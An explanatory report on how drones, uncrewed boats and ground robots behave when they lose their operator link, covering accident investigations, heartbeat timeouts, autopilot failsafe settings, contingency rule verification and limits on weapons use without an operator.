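# Testing What Drones, Vessels and Ground Robots Do When They Lose Contact with Their Operators

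## How uncrewed systems depend on their links, and what a test must show

Uncrewed military systems are aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles with nobody on board. Most depend on a radio link to an operator, who may be nearby or on another continent. Sooner or later that link fails. An enemy may jam it, a hill may block it, the vehicle may move out of range, or a part may break. Radio hardly carries under water, so an uncrewed submarine is out of contact for most of a normal mission. Rules that people wrote beforehand and the software on board determine what a vehicle does while it is out of contact. Lost-link testing tries to establish, before anyone relies on the vehicle, that this behaviour is safe and useful and stays within the limits people have set.

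Armed forces expect such failures to become more common. At a panel reported in *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023), Andrew Metrick of the think tank CNAS said US forces should assume their communications will fail in places, because China and Russia have made them a target. The textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency* lists jamming, false signals and missiles that home in on a transmitter among the threats to data links. One response is to let the vehicle make more decisions itself, and CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) cites reports from Ukraine of basic autonomy guiding drones.

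### Two directions, two routes

The command link carries instructions from the operator to the vehicle, and the return link carries position, status and video back. Civil aviation calls them the uplink and the downlink, as in the US Federal Aviation Administration glossary reproduced in PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*. A lost link means that the operator and vehicle can no longer exchange the messages needed for control, in one direction or both.

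Either link can run over line-of-sight radio, directly between an antenna on the ground and one on the vehicle, unless terrain or the curve of the earth blocks the path. A satellite relay reaches beyond the horizon but adds some delay. Large American drones use both. With the MQ-1B Predator, an armed surveillance drone the US Air Force has since retired, a crew near the runway handled take-off and landing, and a pilot and a sensor operator at a distant base flew the mission by satellite.

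An accident on 8 March 2016 suggests that losing one direction of a link can be at least as dangerous as losing both. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), a crew in Nevada lost both links to a Predator just as the pilot's workstation froze. The aircraft, receiving no commands, began its emergency route back to base. The crew moved control to the second workstation, and for about five seconds both links worked. Then a satellite ground station muted the signal, and when it restored the signal, only the command link came back. The crew had no data on their displays and, in the investigators' phrase, "commanded in the blind", assuming that the aircraft was still on its emergency route. But it had turned back to its earlier heading because the second workstation was commanding it to. That workstation's throttle lever was at idle and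 an autopilot setting was holding the airspeed, so the aircraft descended to maintain its speed until it hit the ground.

The Predator left its emergency route because it was still receiving commands, and the displays did not make this reasonably clear to the crew. If both links had stayed down, it would have kept to the route. The investigators noted that the return link was frequently lost.

In the opposite fault, the operator can still watch the vehicle but can no longer control it. This is serious, but the vehicle can detect that commands have stopped, and the operator can see what it does next. Some research does not examine the difference between these faults. The NASA paper *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, on the loss of control links in civil airspace, acknowledges that a loss may affect the uplink, the downlink or both, but for simplicity studies only total loss, which it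 calls the worst case. Total loss may not be the worst case for an aircraft with a sound emergency route.

### Four conditions that people run together

In a total loss, nothing gets through in either direction. This is the easiest condition to reproduce, since a tester can switch off a transmitter. Most emergency rules are designed for this condition and start the vehicle's contingency plan after a set wait.

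Intermittency means that the link repeatedly drops and recovers. Each drop may start the contingency plan, and each recovery may cancel it, perhaps at a bad moment. A U.S. Air Force report describes an accident on 22 August 2023 that involved a single drop and recovery. An MQ-9A Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, lost its command link three seconds after touching down. Its lost-link logic set full power, and the aircraft took off again. Six seconds after lift-off, the link came back and control passed automatically to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at ground idle from the landing. A test that cuts the link without restoring it could not reproduce this sequence.

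With latency, every message arrives, but late. A relay satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up. A command has to travel up to it and back down, which at the speed of light takes 72,000 ÷ 300,000 = 0.24 seconds, and the picture of the result takes as long again to return. That half-second delay is tolerable in cruise but makes an aircraft awkward to control just above a runway. Under water, where vehicles often signal by sound at roughly 1,500 metres a second, a message to a vehicle 15 km away takes ten seconds. An operator can't steer by hand with that delay but can still approve a plan or change a destination. A latency test, unlike a test of a dead link, therefore has to show which tasks the operator can still do.

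Loss of satellite navigation is separate from loss of the control link. The vehicle stops receiving usable signals from GPS or a similar system and can no longer determine its position, while the operator may still have a perfect connection. People confuse the two partly because a jammer can attack both at once, and partly because lost-link rules often depend on position. A vehicle cannot fly home, for example, if it cannot determine where it is. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 200, Monday 16 September 2019* records a small drone in Western Australia whose GPS malfunctioned while it was returning home. The drone stopped responding to control inputs, disappeared from view, and was not recovered. Even if a return-home rule works every time with good navigation, a tester learns little from that about how the vehicle will behave when navigation and the control link both fail.

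### How much is left to the operator

The effect of losing a link depends on what the operator was doing. Remote control is at one end of the range. The Predator's pilot flew the aircraft from the ground, with automatic aids that held a heading or an airspeed. If the link was lost, the pilot could no longer fly the aircraft, and it had only its preprogrammed plan to follow.

Beyond remote control, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a handbook for Pentagon test engineers, distinguishes three arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, the system recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts with no oversight. (For weapons, US policy asks something narrower: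 whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.)

The guidebook's example on land is an imaginary ground vehicle that mixes these arrangements. It drives itself on clear roads, but when it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator takes it through the one-lane stretch, and then it resumes driving itself. If the link is down at the roadworks, the request for help doesn't reach the control room, so someone must have decided in advance how long the vehicle waits and whether it is acceptable for it to stand at that roadside.

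The guidebook's maritime example is an undersea vehicle whose software cycles through observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Such a vehicle may run unsupervised because its operators cannot contact it. They influence it before departure, through the mission plan, settings and model of the world that they load. Those settings limit how the vehicle can interpret its sensor data. Losing contact changes little in how the vehicle behaves, but it means that nobody can correct a bad setting.

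Supervised autonomy is probably the hardest of these to test for a lost link, because the vehicle receives nothing from its supervisor both when the supervisor has no objection and when the link has failed. Unless the designers give the vehicle a separate way to check the link, it will carry on in both cases, and its behaviour will not show that supervision has ended. The Department of Defense tells testers to evaluate a system with and without human intervention, including cases where the design expects a person to step in and nobody does. It also tells them to test the transitions between the three arrangements, since one system may move among all three in a single mission.

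### Who tests, and when

The developer tests first, in what the Pentagon calls contractor testing. This includes simulations, laboratory work and early field trials, where engineers can cut a link as often as they like and it is acceptable for the vehicle to respond badly.

Developmental testing compares the system with its specification. If a requirement states that an aircraft must turn for home within a set number of seconds of losing commands and hold a given altitude, government engineers cut the link and measure the response time and altitude. The difficulty lies in the requirements, which the guidebook describes as often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable for autonomous behaviour. Its example is a robot arm that must not touch any object but must also grasp a tool. A lost-link rule can contain a similar contradiction, for instance if it requires a vehicle to return by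 the shortest route but forbids it to enter the airspace along that route.

Operational testing then shows whether ordinary users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. For cybersecurity tests at this stage, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and an operationally representative environment, which may include operators, maintainers, training and written procedures. The 2016 Predator accident shows why these matter for lost links too. The pilot had 74 hours in the aircraft. The emergency checklists covered a frozen workstation and a lost link separately but not together, and the frozen workstation could not perform the first step for a lost link. A test in which an expert crew worked through one fault at a time might not have revealed any of these problems.

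The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires the military's operational test agencies to judge AI-enabled and autonomous systems on their effectiveness and suitability, including how well people and machine work together. The agencies draw on data from the contractor and from developmental tests, so the results of a developer's simulated link loss can count as evidence in the operational evaluation. The manual also requires a set of test data that developers never see, so that they cannot tune a system to the test. Its procedures do not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI.

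These stages used to follow one another, but the guidebook calls for them to overlap and continue after delivery, because developers may now update a vehicle's software weekly or daily, and an update can change what the vehicle does without its operator. The guidebook acknowledges that testing quickly conflicts with testing well. *Trends*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, quotes an industry view that such guidebooks move vendors from "trust us" to "prove it". For lost links, that proof has to cover three questions.

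### What a lost-link test asks

Engineers use verification to check whether a system's behaviour matches its specification. A Predator flying out of Incirlik in Turkey lost its link on 21 August 2017 and crashed. It never attempted the emergency mission programmed for a lost link, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Predator Accident Investigation Released* describes the loss of monitoring and control as permanent, so the crew could not intervene afterwards.

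The rules an uncrewed system follows when it loses its link include the numbers that people enter. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) describes a small drone that lost its link off a beach in New South Wales, waited 30 seconds and set off for its home position, as designed. Someone had entered a northern-hemisphere latitude for a map reference point, which put "home" about 1,200 km to the north, and a test of the software alone would not have caught the error.

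**Did it stay within its limits?** Limits are boundaries that must hold regardless of what the rest of the software does: areas the vehicle may not enter, heights it may not leave, and actions it may not take without a person. They need a separate check because a vehicle can follow its route exactly and still cross a boundary. As an example of lost-link procedures not going as the crew expected, *UAS Contingency Management* (Fern, Rorie and Shively) cites an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, that entered restricted airspace around Washington in 2010.

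**Were the rules right for the situation?** Answering this question is called validation, which means judging whether a system meets the real need in the most realistic setting available. This is by far the hardest question to settle because, according to the guidebook, a behaviour that is desirable in one situation is often undesirable in another, and nobody can list all the situations beforehand.

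On 24 September 2020, a Reaper landing in Kuwait lost its command link because another crew was trying to launch a different Reaper on the same line-of-sight frequency. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) explains that the landing aircraft rolled into the beam of that crew's antenna and received two signals at once. It began an uncontrolled left turn, then attempted a take-off at full power, as its built-in lost-link procedure required. The aircraft ran off the runway, causing a loss of about $42 million but no injuries.

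The investigators blamed the misused frequency and the crossing of the beam, not the procedure. Still, full power makes sense for an aircraft that loses contact just above the runway and needs height and time, but is a poor response for one already on the ground and turning. A tester with only the specification would have recorded that the link failed and the engine went to full power, and marked the result as correct.

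Testing the rules themselves requires varying them and observing the effect on everyone else. Fern and colleagues had twelve retired air traffic controllers handle simulated busy traffic over Southern California that included one uncrewed aircraft. After losing its link, the aircraft turned back after one minute, turned back after eight, or kept to its planned course. Other runs had an emergency landing for low oil pressure or no emergency at all. Aircraft came too close to one another an average of 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after one minute and 0.46 times in the emergency landing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The controllers seem to have coped with every procedure. However, twelve people are too few to show that the procedures are equally safe, and a drone operator had a scripted call ready to tell the controller about each emergency.

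## How a vehicle detects a lost link and chooses what to do

A vehicle's software can detect a lost link only indirectly, when messages it was due to receive do not arrive. Before the vehicle sets off, people set how long messages must be missing before it treats the link as lost, and the rules for what it does next.

### From a missed heartbeat to a declared loss

Each side of a link sends a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals, so that the other side can detect whether the link is working. Many small drones do this with MAVLink, an open message format for uncrewed vehicles. MAVLink does not specify the interval or how many missed heartbeats count as a lost link. According to its *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, equipment on a radio link typically sends one heartbeat a second and treats the other side as disconnected after four or five missed heartbeats.

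A ground station has to send heartbeats even when it has no commands to give, so that a vehicle under supervised autonomy can tell a silent supervisor from a dead link. MAVLink also requires a faulty component to stop sending heartbeats. If another part of the program keeps sending them after the control software has frozen, the vehicle will treat the link as healthy even though nobody can command it. A tester should therefore freeze the control software as well as switch off the transmitter.

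Heartbeats from the ground show only that the command link works. If only the return link fails, the vehicle still receives them and carries on while the operator's display goes blank. *Plane Failsafe Function*, from the manual of the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes a setting for this case, which the user has to select. With it, the autopilot treats the link as lost when the aircraft's radio reports that the ground station is not receiving the aircraft's status messages. Another setting monitors heartbeats alone.

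The software declares the link lost when the silence reaches the timeout. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues describe what a large civil aircraft should then do. It changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. It generally keeps to its current route for a set period so that controllers can move other traffic out of the way. After that, it starts the second part of its contingency plan, which may be a diversion, a holding pattern or the rest of the planned flight. If the link comes back, the pilot and the controllers still have to agree how the aircraft will rejoin its flight plan, and the event ends only when it has rejoined.

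The hard part is deciding when to declare the link lost. Sakakeeny and colleagues compare a failing link to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel. Scraps of speech get through for a while, so it is difficult to say when the call was lost. A timeout settles this by declaring the link lost after a set time without contact.

### How long to wait

Suppose a drone should receive one heartbeat a second and the radio loses 20% of them, each independently of the others. If the drone declares the link lost after three misses in a row, a false alarm occurs whenever three losses follow a heartbeat that got through. The chance of such a sequence starting at any given second is 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064, which gives about 23 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five misses reduces this to about one an hour, and waiting for ten reduces it to one in about 3,400 hours. But the drone also flies farther before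 it reacts. At 25 metres a second, it flies 75 metres if it waits for three misses and 250 metres if it waits for ten.

On these figures, waiting for ten misses adds 175 metres and gets rid of nearly all the false alarms. But the calculation depends heavily on each heartbeat being lost independently, and real outages tend to come in bursts. A link that drops for twelve seconds in every minute also loses 20% of its heartbeats, and it would trigger both rules sixty times an hour. A designer therefore can't work out a good timeout from the average loss rate alone.

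Developers have long argued about how many seconds a vehicle should wait before responding to a lost link. In *Copter GCS failsafe*, an ArduPilot discussion about the autopilot's automatic response to losing its ground control station (GCS), Mackay (2014) worried that a proposed five-second rule would cause unexpected returns and landings, for instance when a user unplugged a telemetry radio after connecting it. Five seconds is now the default for multicopters, according to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*. The drone maker DeltaQuad gives a default of 60 seconds in its manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. For large civil aircraft, Sakakeeny and colleagues cite a working paper presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, that sets the wait at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere.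 At 160 knots, the cruising speed in their simulation, an aircraft covers about 20 km in four minutes.

Such long waits are tolerable because the aircraft is following a route that controllers already know. By contrast, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from the manual of the other main open-source autopilot, warns that the timeout must be short when someone is steering a drone by hand, because the drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received until the timeout expires.

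Designers can also split the wait into two stages. By default, after most failsafes trigger, PX4 makes the aircraft hold position for a set time before it returns or lands. Users can lengthen this delay on long-range flights so that brief dropouts do not send the aircraft home. When an ArduPilot plane loses its hand controller's signal, it first circles, since turning may help the antenna pick the signal up again. If the signal returns while it circles, the plane resumes what it was doing; otherwise it flies home. A false alarm then delays the flight by a few seconds, which seems better than relying on either a short or a long timeout alone. This approach is worse where circling is dangerous, as in dense traffic or within range of enemy guns.

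### The options and what they assume

Every contingency plan relies on conditions that may have changed since it was written. The table lists the conditions each usual action requires.

| Action | Fuel or battery | Terrain and surroundings | Navigation | Home point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Enough to wait and then land | Clear space at the holding point | A usable position estimate | Not needed at first |
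| Climb to regain contact | Enough for the climb and what follows | An obstacle is blocking the link, and the air above is free | A reliable height | Not needed at first |
| Return | Enough for the whole way back, including any headwind | The return height clears everything on the way | A position fix throughout | Correct and still safe |
| Divert to another site | Enough to reach it | A clear route and a usable site | A position fix throughout | Replaced by the other site's coordinates |
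| Land at once | Very little | Safe ground directly below | A local position estimate, or at least a height | Not needed |
| Continue the mission | Enough for the remaining route and the landing | The planned route is still clear | As good as the mission requires | Needed if the route ends there |
| End the flight deliberately | None | Nobody and nothing valuable below | None | Not needed |

Returning to the launch point is a common default, and it relies on the most unstated assumptions. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* explains that a multicopter first climbs to at least 15 metres, unless the user has chosen another height, and then flies to its launch point or to a nearer rally point, a safe alternative that the user has set beforehand. Fifteen metres is enough to clear a house but not a ridge or a tall wood. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* describes the same basic pattern of a climb followed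 by a direct path. A fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe landing path, however, and if nobody has defined a landing, by default it flies to its home point and stays in the air.

The home point can also be wrong, as in the Australian case where a mistyped latitude put it 1,200 km away. According to ArduPilot's *RTL Mode (Return To Launch)*, a plane first sets its home point when its satellite receiver gets a fix, so a user who arms the aircraft before then cannot rely on it to return home. If the aircraft launches from a ship or a moving truck, the launch point is out of date within minutes.

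PX4 has a separate safeguard against running out of battery. It compares the flight time left in the battery with the time needed to get home, including the climb and the landing, and turns the aircraft back when the two are equal. If PX4 has no estimate of the remaining flight time, for example because the user has not entered the capacity of a battery that PX4 measures itself, the safeguard never triggers and gives no warning. A test of the link-loss rule close to home with a fully charged battery would not reveal the missing estimate.

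If navigation fails as well, PX4 tries a series of fallbacks in order. An aircraft flying itself tries to return if it has a valid global position and home point. Otherwise it lands if it can still estimate its local position, and simply descends if it can't. Before descending, a fixed-wing aircraft circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case its position estimate recovers.

Climbing to regain contact makes sense when a hill is blocking the signal. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes an approach in which the aircraft either climbs or returns to the last waypoint where it had a link. Neither helps if a transmitter has broken, and climbing may worsen jamming by giving the jammer a clearer line of sight to the aircraft.

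The right action also changes as the mission goes on. A vehicle on the ground should usually stay there. An ArduPilot multicopter that has landed with its motors still armed disarms them at once. An ArduPilot plane that loses its ground station could run its motor on the ground, so the manual recommends removing the propeller for ground tests if possible. Breaking off a landing may be more dangerous than finishing it, so ArduPilot users can set a multicopter to continue. Late in a long flight, the destination may be closer than home. The US aviation standards body RTCA has issued guidance for this phase. As Sakakeeny and colleagues summarise it, the aircraft flies to the last point that controllers cleared it to, completes its published arrival route if it is already on one, and then makes a published approach and lands.

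The choice depends just as much on the vehicle's surroundings. Nagarajan and colleagues discuss a planned drone delivery to a North Sea wind farm, in which the drone could return home or, as a last resort, crash deliberately into the sea. They reject a deliberate crash for a drone carrying aid to a disaster area, because nobody knows where a crash would be safe and the drone may be needed for more deliveries. For small underwater vehicles, the ground-station program QGroundControl offers a choice of warning the operator, disarming, holding depth or surfacing. A vehicle that surfaces can use radio again, but ships can hit it and an enemy can see it.

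### A complete set of rules: DesCert

Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, wrote out one set of contingency rules in full and checked it by machine. Their project, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to make safety-critical software easier to certify. The test case was a small surveillance rotorcraft running ArduPilot, with extra software to handle emergencies. For a lost link the rules are:

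1. If no heartbeat arrives for 3 seconds, the software declares the link lost.
2. The drone flies to a rally point that planners chose before the flight, and hovers there.
3. It tries to re-establish contact, which must last for 5 seconds without a break.
4. If that fails, it returns to its launch point and the mission ends.
5. If it succeeds, the drone heads back to its last waypoint and resumes the mission, and the software adds one to a count of disruptions.
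6. Once the count reaches three, the software treats the link as unreliable, and the drone returns to its launch point and ends the mission.

Rally points must lie inside the geofence, the boundary the drone may not cross, and should be suitable places to go, for example within line of sight of the ground station. Planners assign rally points to particular stretches of the route. The battery level that triggers a return must be high enough to bring the drone home from anywhere on its route, but the designers guarantee this only in normal conditions.

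The software gives low battery the highest priority among the emergencies it handles, followed by loss of GPS, a breach of the geofence and, last, a lost link. A drone that loses its link with an almost empty battery therefore lands where it is instead of flying to the rally point. This ranking follows from the order of the mission's aims, in which protecting people and other aircraft comes first, avoiding a crash second, and completing the mission fifth out of six.

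Shankar and colleagues first wrote the rules for each emergency separately and found that some rules conflicted. The low-battery rule was to return to the launch point, but the drone could not return without GPS, and the rules for losing GPS had a lower priority. They solved this by adding a state in which a drone with a low battery and no GPS lands immediately. Tests that triggered one emergency at a time would have missed this conflict.

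They then used a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a stated property. For a lost link, it verified that the drone is not in normal flight once the count of disruptions has exceeded three. The written rule takes effect at three, however, so the proof does not cover a count of exactly three. Another tool generated tests from the rules for low battery, using values just either side of each threshold, such as 19.99 and 20.01. The equivalent for a lost link would be to stop the heartbeats for 2.9 seconds in one test and 3.1 in another.

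None of this can show that 3 seconds and 5 seconds are good values. The link in the earlier calculation loses 20% of its heartbeats at random. If contact "without a break" means five heartbeats in a row, a five-second attempt on that link has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of succeeding. The drone would abandon its mission about two times in three, even though most heartbeats still arrive.

### How PX4 and ArduPilot compare

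The open-source autopilots leave most of these choices to the user. In PX4 the user sets the timeout and picks an action, from a warning through hold, return and land to stopping the motors or shutting down all control. If several failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the most severe action. For example, if the user has chosen "return" for loss of manual control and "land" for loss of the ground station, an aircraft that loses both will land. Unlike DesCert, which ranks the emergencies, PX4 ranks the responses. This rule is simpler and always selects an action, but if the aircraft is over a lake, landing is probably the wrong one.

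ArduPilot's multicopter software also offers a choice of actions, and it lands the drone instead of returning it home when the GPS position is unusable. Users can set the drone to continue a preprogrammed mission without its ground station. If someone enters an invalid setting, the drone returns home. The lost-link failsafe stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected, whatever the settings. After the link comes back, the two systems also behave differently from each other and from DesCert. An ArduPilot multicopter stays in its fallback mode until the operator changes it, while the DesCert drone resumes its mission by itself.

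This freedom makes testing harder. ArduPilot's multicopter page lists six actions for a lost ground station and three on-off exceptions, which gives 48 combinations before anyone varies the flight mode, battery level or GPS signal quality. According to the forum post *Failsafe updates for radio, GCS, and battery... plus new FS_OPTIONS parameter*, ArduPilot's developers extended their automated tests to cover all the logic and actions of these failsafes when they released version 4.0. PX4 provides a simulation in which users can try combinations of failures. Such tests can show that the autopilot follows its settings, but whoever chooses the settings for a particular vehicle and mission still has to test that choice.

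### What the rules do to other traffic

A contingency plan that works for the vehicle can still disrupt other traffic nearby. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated small cargo aircraft flying into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas alongside about 4,700 real flights recorded on the morning of 18 January 2022. They sent eleven aircraft, ten minutes apart, along each of nine routes, for a total of 99 simulated flights. Four routes were normal flight plans from different directions. Four followed current lost-link guidance, under which an aircraft that has not yet joined a published arrival route flies straight to the start of its landing approach. The ninth took aircraft coming from the southeast around the busiest airspace.

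For each flight, the researchers counted the other aircraft that came within 1,000 feet vertically and within 3 or 5 nautical miles horizontally. The standard lost-link route from the southeast crossed directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. Using the 3-mile limit, the median was six aircraft on that route, five on the normal route and three on the detour. From the southwest, the lost-link route had a lower median than the normal route at 5 miles (four aircraft against six) but a higher one at 3 miles (three against two).

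The recorded aircraft could not react, so the figures indicate how many aircraft a controller or another pilot would have had to move, not how many near-collisions there would have been. The sample is also small, covering only arrivals at one airport on one morning. Flights on the same route could meet between zero and eight aircraft, depending on when they set off. Even so, a simple, predictable route can still be the worst one available.

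Fern and colleagues had twelve retired air traffic controllers each work through all five conditions twice, in runs of 17 minutes. The controllers coped with every procedure about equally well. As a measure of workload, the researchers timed how long a controller took to accept an aircraft from the neighbouring sector, and the averages ranged from 57.5 to 62.7 seconds. Other aircraft crossed the sector about as quickly in every condition.

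The controllers did have clear preferences, ranking the procedures in the same order for safety, efficiency and workload. They preferred an aircraft that kept to its planned course, followed by one that turned back after eight minutes, one that turned back after one minute, and finally the emergency landing. Fern and colleagues conclude that standard procedures should minimize changes in heading and altitude.

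The researchers are cautious about their null result, with good reason. The controllers had 25 years of experience on average, in a sector known for heavy traffic and used to slow, unusual aircraft. Most of the procedures had been negotiated with the Federal Aviation Administration and aimed to limit disruption, so the experiment did not test a really awkward one. It also had no runs without a drone, which might have shown whether the drone's presence alone added work. The controllers' preferences are probably the more useful finding. They fit the Texas simulation in one respect. In that simulation, an aircraft coming from the southeast met slightly fewer others when it kept to its normal route than when it switched to the standard lost-link route.

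### Standard or tailored plans

Controllers can prepare for a standard procedure, and testers can examine a few rules thoroughly. For these reasons, the ICAO working paper bases its rules on those crewed aircraft already follow when their radios fail. But it also accepts that crowded or complex airspace may need its own procedures, and the flights over Dallas-Fort Worth support that view.

Nagarajan and colleagues want to let the aircraft replan its mission on board. They argue that today's predefined procedures respond to the immediate fault without balancing the mission's goals against the aircraft's survival. Software could instead compare several plans and choose, for example, one that achieves the same goals but keeps an extra landing site within reach. The objection is that such an aircraft is much harder to test, because its route depends on everything it has measured so far. The researchers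 themselves call for flight tests that look for behaviour nobody designed. They also note that a procedure can be predictable to its designers and still surprise nearby pilots who don't know that the link is down.

For military vehicles, predictability is also a security risk. If a drone always flies home in a straight line at a fixed height after losing its link, an enemy who has watched this once or twice can jam the link, wait under the return route and shoot the drone down, or follow it back to the people who launched it. An enemy can exploit fixed thresholds in a similar way. Under the DesCert rules, three well-timed 3-second bursts of jamming would send the drone home for good. Both NASA studies measured effects on civil traffic, so they don't show how large this risk is.

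Controllers need to know the plan for each flight, but the plan can change between flights, so the conflict is smaller than it appears. Planners could prepare several return routes and rally points, choose among them before each flight, and tell only those who have to keep clear. Each route would need its own check for terrain, fuel and landing sites, so a unit could use only as many routes as it has the resources to check.

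An enemy can still end a mission by jamming the link, even if the vehicle varies its route. Only a plan that continues the mission without the link prevents this, but the operator then cannot call the vehicle back while the link is down. That may be acceptable for an unarmed surveillance drone, but whether it is acceptable for an armed one depends on what the fallback mode permits the drone to do without an operator.

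## What a system may do without an operator, and how limits are enforced

When a vehicle loses its link, the contingency plan determines where it goes, and the fallback mode determines what it may do on the way. In practice, this mode is a list of which functions may continue, which must stop as soon as the mode begins, and which may continue only for a set time. A drone on its way home may keep filming, for example, but someone has to decide separately whether it may also fire.

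### Permissions that continue, stop or expire

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) sets out what the Pentagon expects of such a list for weapons. A vehicle should go to a safe state when it unexpectedly loses communications for a set time. It should not select and engage targets that a person has not already chosen, and targets that a person has approved should have an expiry time suited to the mission. The table applies these rules to an imaginary armed surveillance drone, with illustrative entries for flight and sensors.

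| Function | After a lost link | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, navigating, avoiding collisions | Continues | Geofence and fuel |
| Recording video | Continues | Storage space |
| Choosing new targets to attack | Stops at once | Until a person is back in control |
| Attacking a target that a person approved | Stops at once or expires | Time set at approval |
| Carrying out a command that arrives late | Expires | Age of the message |
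| Acting on newly learned behaviour | Not permitted | Until engineers have validated it |

The time limit on an approval to attack runs from when the commander gives it. If a commander approves a target for ten minutes and the link fails after eight, the drone has two minutes left. The weapon's flight time also counts, because the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, requires them to complete engagements within a timeframe and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A missile that takes 40 seconds to arrive must therefore leave the drone at least 40 seconds before the deadline.

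A weapon that can't meet these limits must either end the engagement or get more input from its operator. With the link down, it can only end the engagement. The area limit is fairly new. The directive's 2012 version limited only the time, as Scharre (2023) of CNAS noted. Scharre also noted that the standard of proof is now softer, with "sufficient confidence" replacing "ensure".

A link can also fail halfway through an attack. The Department of Defense's safety guide asks for at least two messages before a weapon fires, one to arm it and one to fire it, each requiring a separate deliberate action. The vehicle should act on them only in the right order and should not generate both itself. If the link fails between the two, the drone cannot finish the sequence alone, but it may fly home with the weapon armed.

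The guide defines a safe state in two ways, and whether that counts as safe depends on the definition. The main text defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the situation, and it counts "weapons armed" as safe while a vehicle is engaging a target. The glossary defines a safe state as one in which the system cannot harm humans or other entities. An armed drone circling over a battlefield could meet the first definition and fail the second, so a test plan has to state which definition it uses.

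### Stopping or carrying on with the mission

Designers can have a vehicle stop everything except what it must do to stay safe, or let it continue towards the aim its commander stated beforehand, within limits set at the same time.

Stopping is easier to test than continuing the mission, because the vehicle has few things left to do. It also guards against changes that the operator can no longer tell the vehicle about. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a hypothetical cargo flight in which a motorway accident brings rescue helicopters into the drone's planned path. Without a link, the drone might not detect them until it was close. In a war, friendly troops may have moved into the target area or a ceasefire may have begun, and a drone that has not been told could fire a missile it cannot recall.

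If a system carries on after losing contact, a jammer cannot end its mission just by cutting the link. An undersea vehicle that stopped whenever it lost contact would never reach its destination, so the safety guide calls for vehicles to distinguish planned losses of communications from unexpected ones. Stopping can also harm others, as when a ground vehicle halts and blocks a convoy under fire. The Department of Defense's directive makes some allowance for this by defining minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

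Much of the disagreement is about how long an order remains appropriate after contact is lost. An order to photograph a bridge is probably still valid after an hour, but an order to attack the vehicles parked beside it may be wrong within minutes. This favours deciding separately for each function what a system may do without an operator, so that a drone can continue its reconnaissance while its weapons stay locked.

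Someone has to turn the commander's intent into items that software can check. An autopilot can't act on "delay the enemy's crossing" until a planner has specified a route, an area, a time window and the permitted actions. Broad labels such as "autonomous weapons" don't help much because, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what the term means. A tester can check something more specific, such as whether a release circuit has power.

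### Fences, clocks and cut-off switches

When nobody can supervise a function that affects safety, the Department of Defense's guide calls for limits on how long the function runs, where it runs and how it may move the vehicle.

A geofence is usually a shape on a map with a floor and a ceiling. The drone's autopilot needs to check the fence itself, even if a server also checks the drone's orders. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a system that lets an AI language model direct small drones. In its flight tests, a script ordered a drone in flight to a point 30 metres outside its fence. The server that handles such orders refused, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. But a drone that has lost its link receives no orders for the server to reject, and wind or a bad position estimate can still carry it over the boundary.

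A time limit is the simplest kind of limit to enforce, because a clock works without radio or a map. The clock should be an onboard counter that GPS cannot reset. Otherwise, an enemy could extend the deadline by faking GPS signals.

How long a vehicle can keep going before it must head home for lack of fuel depends on what it does in that time. A drone that has fuel for 60 minutes, is 25 minutes from home and must land with 10 minutes in reserve can circle where it is for 25 minutes. If it flies directly away from home instead, it must turn back after 12.5 minutes, because every minute outward adds a minute to the return.

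Abort rules end a particular activity when a stated condition occurs. In the safety guide's example, a drone flying a fixed pattern meets another aircraft and has to break off and head for another waypoint. Under the guide, an abort should leave the vehicle in a safe state, and that transition should have its own tests. After the vehicle loses its link, the only abort rules that still work are those whose conditions it can detect itself.

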